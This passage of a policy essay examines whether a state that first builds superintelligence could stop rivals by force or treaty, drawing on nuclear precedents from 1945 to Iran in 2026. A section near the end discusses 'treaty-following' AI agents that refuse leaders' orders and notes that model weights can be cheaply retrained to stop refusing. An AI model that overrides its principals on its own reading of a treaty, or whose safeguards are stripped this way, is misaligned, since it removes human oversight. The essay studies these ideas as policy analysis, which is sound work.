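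Real attempts wouldn't be independent. The first mover may not know how good its methods are. If they are equally likely to stop 99% of attempts or 91%, the average is still 95%, but the chance of stopping all 40 rises from 13% to about 35%, because most of the failures would happen if the methods were poor. Followers could also learn from each other's failures, which would lower the chance of stopping them all. A first mover that stopped 99% of attempts in the first year, and one percentage point fewer each year after that, would have only about a 10% chance of doing so.

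Better detection helps less if it comes late. If the first mover began with a 95% chance of stopping each attempt and halved its failure rate every year, its chance of stopping every attempt over the decade would be about 67%. Even if it became perfect after the first year, that chance would be only 81%, because it would already have faced four attempts at 95%.

Deterring attempts could help as much as stopping them. If the first mover deterred three out of four attempts and had a 99% chance of stopping each of the rest, it would have about a 90% chance of stopping them all over ten years. But as training gets cheaper, more groups will be able to try. If there were one attempt in the first year and the number doubled annually, there would be 1,023 in ten years. A first mover with a 99.74% chance of stopping each one would have about a 7% chance of stopping them all.

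The calculation assumes that the strategy fails if even one follower succeeds. That is reasonable if the follower can hand out copies, but too strict if the first mover can find and contain a new superintelligence before it spreads.

### How targets would respond

The targets partly determine how many attempts there are and how many the first mover can stop. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND describes denial, punishment and reassurance as three ways to avert an attack on an AI project. Mueller writes mainly about how the United States and China might protect their own projects, but notes that a state that already had AGI might attack others to keep its lead. Those others would then need the same protection.

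Denial means making an attack unlikely to work. A follower could hide its project, build it underground, defend it against missiles or keep spare sites, perhaps in friendly countries. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller all recommend some of these measures to the United States, and any follower could use them too. Mueller warns that they can be expensive and that an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. This is a serious problem for a country protecting a whole AI industry, but less so for a follower that needs only one of several projects to survive, although secrecy and dispersal would slow all its projects. Mueller also counts striking first as a form of denial, and a frightened follower might attack the first mover's data centres.

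Deterrence by punishment means threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack would help it. A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable against heavy bombing but much less so against a small or ambiguous attack. The first mover would therefore have reason to keep its attacks limited and hard to trace, but Mueller points out that attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less, so the first mover might have only its weakest tools to use against its most capable followers. A state without nuclear weapons could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on the first mover's friends. It could also build its data centres near people's homes, so that a strike on them would be more likely to start a wider war.

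Reassurance means giving the attacker less reason to attack. A follower could admit inspectors, or leave its data centres exposed so that the first mover could destroy them if the follower broke its word. The first mover would much prefer this response, but it conflicts with denial. A follower that has hidden its chips can't easily prove that it has declared them all, and one that declares them gives the first mover a list of targets. It will take that risk only if it expects to be left alone afterwards and can accept the future the first mover offers. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that went into a disastrous war out of desperation.

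### Policing allies

The first mover would have to stop its friends as well as its enemies, because a friendly government could also lose control of a superintelligence or fail to protect the weights from thieves. Friendly countries may have plenty of chips. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI couldn't trace to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, and some of the latter are probably in the first mover's own country. Parshall's 30,000 inspections a year are for the United States alone, and an American first mover would have to carry them out at home before it could credibly demand them abroad.

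Most of the means in the table are hard to use on an ally. Bombing one would end the alliance, and sanctions or sabotage might end it more slowly. Chip denial needs allied help, because the companies an American government would depend on are largely in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Washington would be asking these countries to keep chips from everyone else while giving up superintelligence themselves. They could threaten to stop cooperating, and an ally that made the chips would be among the hardest to cut off from them.

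A first mover can more easily pressure allies that rely on it for protection. In the 1970s the United States used that dependence to push South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programmes. But Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons, so they could refuse a demand about AI with less fear of attack. The pressure also weakens if allies doubt that the protection will last, and an overwhelmingly powerful first mover might give them reason to doubt it.

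Preventive attacks would also endanger allies. Iran struck American-owned data centres in neighbouring Gulf states, which were much easier to reach than the United States. Governments that host a first mover's bases or computers could expect similar retaliation, and some might refuse to let it attack from their territory.

The first mover could exempt its closest allies, but each exemption would add another developer that might lose control and another target for theft. It could instead give them a share in running its superintelligence. Mueller suggests that even a group that excluded China might reassure Beijing, if Beijing thought America's allies would restrain the United States. The allies could do that only if they had a real say in how the United States used the system, including whether to attack anyone.

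## What happened when states used force against nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a first mover facing followers. After one state built them, others set out to build their own, and governments have bombed several nuclear programmes and decided against bombing others.

### The American monopoly

The United States was the only state with atomic bombs for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (Asterisk, *How Long Until Armageddon?*). In April 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Harry Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* that no other country could build the bomb for some years. But he thought it practically certain that the United States would not stay the only one, partly because scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process.

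Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that two weeks after Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin set up a committee to build a Soviet bomb, and a small project became a crash programme. The US monopoly on the bomb also made him harder to bargain with. American diplomats had hoped he would be more willing to compromise at a meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, but he refused to give way because he feared that concessions would look weak and invite more pressure. Stimson came to a similar view after the war, concluding in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that the bomb couldn't serve as a direct lever to change Russia because the Russians would resent any such demand too much.

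Some Americans wanted to use force instead. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces the idea through classified memos, military journals and speeches. Admiral Ralph Ofstie urged a preventive nuclear war in a memo to the Navy's General Board. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the relevant paragraphs for Truman to consider. Much of this was closer to pre-emption than prevention, since it assumed that a Soviet attack was coming.

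The loudest calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in August that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, went further and said, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week," according to Time's *Background For War* (1950). The Air Force relieved him of his post.

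Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into these years, but agrees that many Americans disliked the thought of striking first. It was also unclear what would justify an attack, since neither Soviet threats against capitalism nor building a bomb was an act of war.

The military case for attacking was weak as well. A committee reported to the Joint Chiefs in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without defeating the country, and might unite its people against the United States. American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe and the war to drag on much as the Second World War had. By 1950 there was also a risk of nuclear retaliation. Time guessed that the Soviet Union had hidden between 10 and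 60 finished bombs, which an attack on the factories would miss. That was probably too high, since Holloway reports that the Soviets had enough plutonium for only their third bomb at the end of December 1949. But a government deciding whether to attack had to allow for the higher estimate.

In April 1950 a government policy paper listed war as an option for the United States but recommended a rapid build-up of Western strength instead (*Excerpts from NSC-68*).

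The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, which shows how easily a first mover can misjudge how long its lead will last. During its nuclear monopoly, the United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union partly because it was too weak to win quickly. A first mover whose superintelligence gave it a decisive advantage would have less reason to hold back.

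### China in 1963 and 1964

By the early 1960s the United States was far stronger, and the next follower, China, had no bomb to retaliate with. President John F. Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. According to political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the options included small nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan. American officials rejected them all, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. China tested a bomb in 1964.

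The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear programme during a border crisis in 1969, when China already had a small arsenal, but held back. The United States had considered an attack before China had the bomb, and both superpowers chose to accept a nuclear-armed China.

### Iraq, 1981

Iraq was a much easier target. It had no nuclear weapons, it was already at war with Iran, and its programme depended on one large French-supplied reactor that had not yet started up. Israeli agents had already damaged the reactor cores in France in 1979, and Iranian jets had hit the site in 1980 but done little harm.

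On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in under two minutes and lost no one. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. American officials have credited the raid with sparing them a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, disputes nearly all of this, starting with how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Estimates differ enormously, and the table converts them into the time needed to produce 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb.

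| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 8 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | About 4 months |

All of these assume that Iraq could have made the plutonium without anyone stopping it, which Reiter thinks very unlikely. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have visited every few weeks. To get enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than its research needed, and France could have cut off the supply.

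Reiter also argues that the raid made Saddam Hussein try harder. Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a secret bomb. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their factories. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osiraq was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

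Tamsett's best argument is that without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which was technically harder, and it still had no bomb ten years later. Reiter answers that Iraq probably wouldn't have had one by 1991 anyway, because it hadn't solved other problems such as how to set off the explosion. Iraq was also making progress on enrichment, and Jafar expected it to have enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

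Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses newer Iraqi sources and reaches a conclusion between the two. It finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower route but also set off a covert weapons programme that hadn't existed before. Reiter, by contrast, says Saddam had already ordered a bomb in December 1979, relying on the memoirs of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several colleagues and inspectors have accused of exaggerating his role. If Hamza is wrong, Israel's attack on a research project led Iraq to start a weapons programme.

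Braut-Hegghammer's account is the most persuasive, because it explains both the surge in effort after 1981 and the failure to finish by 1991. The net delay still can't be measured, because it depends on what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor under inspection. It is easier to establish that foreigners lost information. They were watching Iraq's main nuclear site every day before the raid, but afterwards the important work was done in places they didn't know about.

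The United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites heavily during the 1991 Gulf War, but many bombs missed, and some plants survived because the Americans did not know they existed or where they were. Iraq lost its nuclear programme only after it had lost the war and had to accept inspectors, who found and dismantled much of what the bombing had missed. Force still played a part in this, as in January 1993, when the United States fired cruise missiles at a surviving enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspections.

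### North Korea, 1994, and Syria, 2007

In 1994 the United States came close to attacking North Korea, after IAEA inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants and the country announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then secretary of defence, later recalled the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

North Korea had no known nuclear weapons, but its army could do terrible damage to South Korea. General Gary Luck warned that if the United States carried out a raid like the one on Osiraq, "they will be coming south". The United States and North Korea instead signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel and the promise of new reactors. The deal later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

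North Korea tested a bomb 12 years after the crisis. Nobody can tell how much of that delay was due to the deal, or how long a strike would have delayed the programme if it hadn't started a war. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, treats the period as evidence that engagement works better than isolation. The evidence is modest, since North Korea still ended up with the bomb.

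Force worked best in Syria. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet started up. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush thought the raid would be militarily easy but feared "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning. Few governments condemned Israel afterwards. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide the evidence from the IAEA, and there is no public evidence that it built another reactor. Syria was poor, relied on foreign help and had only one reactor, and from 2011 it was also fighting a civil war.

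Braut-Hegghammer's brief offers an explanation for the difference between Syria and Iraq. A state that has barely begun may give up after an attack because starting again costs too much. A state that is further along has more experts and more powerful people with an interest in continuing, so an attack may slow its work but make it more determined. A state that already knows how to produce bomb material may hurry to build a bomb after an attack. The brief, published in 2011, used Iran as its main example of such a state.

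### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran had the most advanced nuclear programme that any state had attacked. By October 2023 it could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). Iran also had several enrichment plants, some of them deep underground, ballistic missiles, and armed allies across the Middle East. It had stopped short of building a bomb, hoping that the ability to build one quickly would give it some of the protection that a bomb would.

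For a while this seemed to work. The study finds that fear of pushing Iran towards a bomb probably helped restrain the American response to attacks by Iran's allies after October 2023. Iranian officials then began openly threatening to build nuclear weapons if an enemy crossed certain lines. But during 2024 Iran's allies and conventional forces grew weaker, and its leaders increasingly saw the programme as something they had to protect. They quietly moved closer to being able to make a weapon while trying to calm tensions. The study concludes that the programme was supposed to deter an attack but invited one.

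Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States then struck three nuclear sites. According to CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran*, Iran's supreme leader had probably not decided to build a bomb, but American officials thought their chance to stop one was closing. The first mover would follow similar reasoning under "race then prevent". A follower that stops just short of superintelligence, hoping to stay safe while keeping the option open, could provoke an attack in the same way.

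The 12-day campaign against Iran destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *Military force may have delayed Iran's nuclear ambitions* reports that an early American intelligence estimate put the delay to the nuclear programme at less than six months. CSIS's *Inside Trump's Strike on Iran's Nuclear Program* called the attack probably the right decision, because leaving the programme half destroyed would have been the worst outcome.

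Later evidence supports the attackers' case more than the first estimate did. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged sites. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) quotes him as including the sites hit in 2026. By November, 17 months after the first strikes, Iran wasn't known to have built a bomb. The prediction that an attack would make it hurry to build one has not come true so far.

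The United States went to war with Iran again during those 17 months, on 28 February 2026. Donald Trump gave stopping an Iranian bomb as one of the main reasons, though he had said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the programme. When a reporter asked him in 2025 whether he would bomb Iran again if it revived its programme, he answered "Without question" (DePetris, 2025, *What lessons are foreign leaders taking from Donald Trump's Iran bombing?*). Some analysts had expected repeated attacks, including Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, who argued that Iran would probably rebuild in hidden or deeply buried sites after a strike and that its enemies might have to keep attacking for years.

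The second war did much more harm than the raid on Osiraq. More than three months after it began, Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. The Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) describes a fragile ceasefire, high fuel prices and an Iranian drone attack that damaged Kuwait's main airport. The Stimson Center (2026), an American research institute, expected Iran to come out of the war "battered but not broken", because air strikes alone can't topple a government.

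The bombing also left the most dangerous material unaccounted for. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs, a number Grossi has also used. Inspectors should check such material every month, but the agency withdrew them by the end of June 2025 because the attacks had made their work unsafe, and Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) stresses that the 440.9 kilograms is an old estimate. The agency doesn't know how much uranium Iran has now, where it is or whether enrichment has stopped. It still inspects the nuclear power station at Bushehr but learns little there about the missing stock.

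The IAEA has never seen the new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency reported that it still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

Both sides can therefore find support in the same facts. The attacks destroyed most of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium and have kept it out of use for well over a year. They did not remove the uranium Iran had already enriched, and they ended the inspections that would have shown what Iran was doing with it. Grossi's finding covers the damaged sites, so it can't rule out work elsewhere. Nobody outside Iran can be sure whether it has a small hidden enrichment plant. If it does, it may be close to a bomb; otherwise, the delay could last for years.

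### Who gets attacked and who doesn't

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) uses a dataset of every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did little to hold states back. The decision to attack depended mainly on how threatened a state felt, and states would accept serious consequences if they thought the target might use the bomb or become more aggressive.

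A state feels more threatened by a follower with which it has a history of violent conflict. Israel bombed Iraq and Syria after fighting wars against both, but it did not bomb Algeria, which may have wanted the bomb and did not have friendly relations with Israel. The follower's type of government also affects how threatened a state feels. In Fuhrmann's survey, every attack on a state without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy, although four democracies, Australia, Britain, France and India, had built or considered building the bomb. Fuhrmann considers it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear plants in the early 1950s.

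The events of 2025 fit this pattern fairly well. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) thought an attack on Iran less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly, but by June 2025 they had. Fuhrmann and Kreps also expected an attack to achieve little, since Iran had spread out its facilities, might be hiding others and had the experts to rebuild them. They seem to have been too pessimistic about the visible plants, but their warning about hidden facilities still applies.

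According to an analysis published by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme at George Washington University, a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to the bomb and falls sharply once it has one. Followers therefore have a reason to hide their work and finish it quickly.

The finding about retaliation fits less well with the most important near-attacks. Fuhrmann himself says that the likely military consequences helped deter the United States from bombing China and North Korea. The finding can still be right on average, but a first mover would care more about a follower like China than about an average one.

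| State | Main danger to an attacker | Attack on its programme | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | An army able to overrun Western Europe | None | 1949 |
| China | A large war in Asia | None | 1964 |
| Iraq | Limited | 1981, 1991 and later | None |
| North Korea | An invasion of South Korea | None | 2006 |
| Syria | Limited | 2007 | None |
| Iran | Missiles, armed allies and the Strait of Hormuz | 2025 and 2026 | None known by December 2026 |

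Someone who favours force could point out that none of the attacked states in the table is known to have the bomb, while all the others have it. Pakistan would also fit this pattern. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons.

This is evidence for force, but it is weaker than it looks because the attackers chose their targets. They bombed the states least able to hit back, and Iraq and Syria were also among the least able to finish a bomb. The states they did not attack had stronger armies, more powerful allies or more capable programmes, all of which would also have helped them get the bomb after an attack. Iraq is also a poor example of what bombing can do by itself, because its programme ended only after a lost war and years of inspections.

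### How far the comparison with AI holds

A first mover's nearest follower would probably be the United States or China, and both already have nuclear weapons. No superpower has bombed the nuclear programme of a state that already had them. The nearest parallels are the Soviet Union in the 1950s and China in 1969, whose rivals discussed attacking but didn't. The only actual attack on a nuclear-armed state's programme came during the Gulf War, when Iraq, itself under attack, fired Scud missiles at Israel's main nuclear site. None of them came close. The successful strikes on other states are better evidence of what a first mover could do to weaker followers.

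The nuclear record may make force look too difficult, because the attackers knew too little about where their targets were. The American officers who wanted to bomb the Soviet Union couldn't see most of the country, and in 1991 American pilots couldn't bomb Iraqi nuclear plants that their government didn't know about. A superintelligence might find many more of a follower's sites, although a small cluster running a finished system would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme.

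Iran's missing uranium shows how much a small, portable stock can matter after an attacker has destroyed the factories that made it. A saved copy of a superintelligence would be far worse, because anyone holding the weights could copy them, while Iran has to enrich more uranium to add to its stock.

Delay is also less useful against AI than against nuclear programmes. Enriching uranium doesn't get much easier from one year to the next, so a state that loses its plants has to spend roughly as much again to replace them. If the cost of training a given AI system falls threefold a year, it falls almost fivefold in 17 months, the time between the first strikes on Iran and November 2026. At tenfold a year, it falls about 26-fold. If the first mover bombed a follower's data centre, the follower could start again after such a delay with a much smaller and less visible one, provided it still had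 access to the better methods. A short delay might be valuable before anyone has superintelligence, because it could give governments time to negotiate.

The biggest difference from the nuclear cases may be what happens if the follower succeeds. Truman and Kennedy could decide against war because the United States could still deter the Soviet Union and China once they had the bomb, and it has lived with their bombs ever since. A first mover that thinks the world can't survive a second superintelligence can't fall back on deterrence. If Fuhrmann and Kreps are right that attackers accept worse consequences when they feel more threatened, it would be more willing to attack than past governments were, even against followers as dangerous as the ones those governments left alone.

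## Whether a treaty after the race could hold

A first mover would have good reason to prefer a treaty to decades of bombing. Followers that signed one would let inspectors into places bombers can't find, leaving the first mover with fewer hidden projects to stop. The first mover would still need force against states that refused to sign or cheated.

### Imposed, bargained and promised treaties

In an *imposed treaty*, the winner writes the terms and the losers sign because refusing would be worse. The treaty lasts only as long as the winner enforces it. After the First World War, the Allies used one to limit Germany's army and sent officers to check compliance. They withdrew the officers in 1927, and by 1935 Germany was openly rearming.

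A *bargained treaty* also offers followers something they want. Aschenbrenner proposes such a treaty in Situational Awareness, though with the threat of force behind it.

A *promised treaty* is one that states make during the race, while more than one of them might still win. Each state promises what it will do if it gets superintelligence first. Under the agreement-first approach, by contrast, nobody may build superintelligence until the parties agree that it is safe.

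| Treaty | What the winner offers | What followers give up | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed | Not to attack states that comply | Their own superintelligence, and control over who inspects them | The winner |
| Bargained | Noninterference and a share of the benefits | Their own superintelligence, in return for those benefits | The winner against followers, and probably nobody against the winner |
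| Promised | Limits on its own power, which it accepts before winning | Attacks on the leader during the race, and their own projects after it | Whatever safeguards the parties set up before anyone wins |

### What the winner could offer

The winner would have a lot of leverage. Aschenbrenner expects China and other adversaries to negotiate once they know they can't win, because they will have no other option. Leaders who had dismissed superintelligence as science fiction would also find the danger easier to believe after seeing what it did, and some might want limits for their own safety.

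The winner might lose little by sharing. If the world economy grew tenfold, a country whose share fell from 20% to 10% would still be five times as rich as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that gains on this scale could make leaders care more about managing the change well than about getting a slightly larger share. The winner would also want followers to know how to control any AI they built. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

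Advanced AI could help negotiate and monitor a treaty. States often withhold information that would make a deal possible, because revealing it would weaken them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could exchange such secrets, report only the agreed terms and forget the rest. An AI inspector might similarly examine a data centre and report only whether it was breaking the rules. But followers would have to trust the inspector, and if the winner had built it, they might reasonably suspect it of spying.

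Aschenbrenner proposes offering noninterference and shared benefits, but "The Free World Must Prevail" doesn't specify how large the share would be, who would decide which uses were peaceful or what would happen if the United States broke its word. Noninterference is also hard to combine with nonproliferation, since American inspectors would need access to Chinese data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how the plan was supposed to work, but they think it assumes that Washington could either intimidate Beijing into accepting the rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

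### Why followers might not believe the winner

The offer runs into the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest express as a simple condition. Let *V* be what an aggressive government would gain by dominating its rivals, and *m* the penalty it would pay for breaking its promise. The promise restrains that government only if

*m* ≥ *V*

If superintelligence really brings a decisive advantage, *V* could be enormous, and few penalties that followers could impose would match it.

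The winner can't make its promise believable by spending money to show good faith. Suppose the United States gave $100 billion to poor countries before the race ended. A government that meant to dominate everyone would pay as readily as one that didn't, because it would have even more to gain from preventing an attack in the meantime. Patell and Guest think a winner would care somewhat about its reputation, since it might rather be admired than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough to make its promise believable.

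The stronger the winner is, the more easily it can get other states to sign a treaty, but the less credible its own promises are, because those states can do less if it cheats. If the United States won and China had a secure second strike, China could probably hold it to its promises, but could also refuse to sign.

Followers' promises would be hard to trust too. A government that expected the winner to break the treaty eventually would have good reason to sign it, take the benefits and keep building in secret.

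### Before and after the winner is known

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some bargains are possible only behind a "veil of ignorance", while nobody knows who will win. A government in that position might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of having all of it. The average is the same, but the guarantee removes an 80% chance of getting nothing. Once a government has won, sharing power means giving up something it already has.

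In a simple model, the room for a bargain shrinks as the outcome of the race becomes more certain. Suppose the winner will take everything, and two governments each value a share *x* of future power at √*x*, so that the first tenth matters much more to them than the last. A government with a probability *p* of winning then values the race at *p*, and would accept any guaranteed share larger than *p*², while its rival would accept any larger than (1 − *p*)². That leaves a share of 2*p*(1 − *p*) to bargain over.

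| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least its rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Aschenbrenner would make his offer near the bottom of this table, where China would settle for the least and the United States would have the least reason to offer more.

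If the loser can still resist, for example with nuclear weapons, the winner can't be sure of getting everything, so it has more reason to compromise than the model implies. But the model overstates the chance of compromise by governments that care mainly about being first and would rather gamble than share.

The veil of ignorance also explains only why governments would sign. The winner will regret signing, so something has to hold it to the agreement. MacAskill takes up this problem in a proposal for a convention to govern the "intelligence explosion", published by Forethought, a research organisation. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI for a month once an expert panel judged that the explosion was beginning. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to help draft treaties on AI, new weapons and resources in space. Ideally this would happen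 while other countries could still make credible threats.

MacAskill considers the objection that these treaties would be unenforceable because the United States would soon have all the power. He replies first that the United States might keep them anyway, and second that the convention could require all further AI development to go through an international project. The second reply is much stronger, but it works by making sure that no single state wins the race.

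Governments can also make early promises too easily. A reader of the proposal commented that some governments might promise large concessions because they didn't expect an intelligence explosion and thought they would never have to keep their word. If one then happened, those governments might be the first to look for a way out of the agreement.

### Whether AI could make promises binding

If the winner's soldiers, engineers and officials were mostly AI systems, a treaty might bind them directly. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose agents that obey their users except when an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would reason about whether the treaty allowed the action. If a president ordered such agents to disarm a signatory and the treaty forbade it, they would refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine "treaty bots", AI systems that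 a third party would run to enforce an agreement on both sides.

*Mind The Gap* (2026), a study of how the law lags behind AI agents, questions whether an AI can reliably make such legal judgements and act on them. Patell and Guest add that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train the model to stop refusing, so followers would have to check that nobody had altered it since the last inspection. Even an obedient model could help with ordinary research whose results people later used to make weapons. To prevent that, the treaty would have to forbid a lot of useful science.

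Patell and Guest also describe ways to restrain the winner from outside the AI. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a signatory. The United States could try to seize the chips first, but it would then have to strike two targets at once. It could also build missiles that shut down when they crossed a foreign border. These would be easier to verify than a weapon that had to judge who started a war, but they wouldn't reassure anyone unless most of the arsenal worked that way.

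A penalty could also be automatic. For example, a switch could cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The nuclear deal with Iran had a roughly similar mechanism. If a party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. One weakness of an automatic switch is that an enemy might fake the signal to disable the data centres before attacking.

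Another approach uses chips with tamper-resistant hardware that limits what the chips can do. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a leading state could put its best model on other states' chips. Those states could use the model privately but not copy it, and the leading state couldn't take it back. Each group of states could also be able to switch off much of the others' compute, which would give the weaker ones something to bargain with. The report itself calls guarantees meant to preserve the balance of power "a big ask". A state could make a narrower promise, such as not to undermine anyone's nuclear deterrent, but in the long run verifying that promise could mean monitoring all of the state's research. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the hardware might take several years to develop.

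Most of these devices work by giving followers power over the winner, so a state that had already won would have little reason to install them. States would therefore have to build and test them during the race, which requires much of the cooperation that racing was supposed to make unnecessary.

Binding promises are also dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that an AI's commitment may be credible only if people can't intervene, which encourages governments to hand over control. Two states might also rush to bind themselves first and make commitments that can't both be kept. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that states could make a permanent agreement that every party later regrets. Permanence is a serious drawback when governments may have to write the rules in a few months for a technology they barely understand.

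### The Baruch Plan

The United States had the only atomic bombs when it offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which advisers wrote for the State Department, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The advisers thought inspectors alone couldn't stop governments from diverting material from their own plants to bombs. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if a government seized the ones on its territory, the others would have warning and it wouldn't gain a decisive lead.

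Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The Soviet Union answered five days later with its own plan.

| Issue | American position | Soviet position | Equivalent question for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Set up controls first, then give up the bombs in stages | Ban the bomb first and destroy all stocks within three months | Does the winner limit its own system before or after followers give up theirs? |
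| Inspection | Let the authority search for uranium and secret plants anywhere | Limit inspection, later offering regular visits to declared plants | Can inspectors enter sites that nobody has declared? |
| Veto | Let no state veto the punishment of a violator | Keep the veto in the Security Council | Can anyone act against the winner? |

Each side's position made sense given what it feared. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it would have lost its advantage before learning whether the Soviet Union had a secret programme, which it did. If the Soviet Union had let inspectors in first, it would have exposed that programme and many of its military sites to a rival that still had bombs. Even after destroying its bombs, the United States would have known how to make more. And since most UN members sided with the United States, giving up the veto would have let it and its friends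 decide when to punish the Soviet Union.

The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini in July, while the talks went on. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb less than three years later.

Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and might have refused any offer, so the Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence that better terms would have worked. It is stronger evidence that a monopoly doesn't make a capable follower sign. A first mover with superintelligence might have far more power than Truman did, but its offer to a nuclear-armed follower would still have to settle who disarms first. Aschenbrenner, like Baruch, would have the follower disarm first.

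### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

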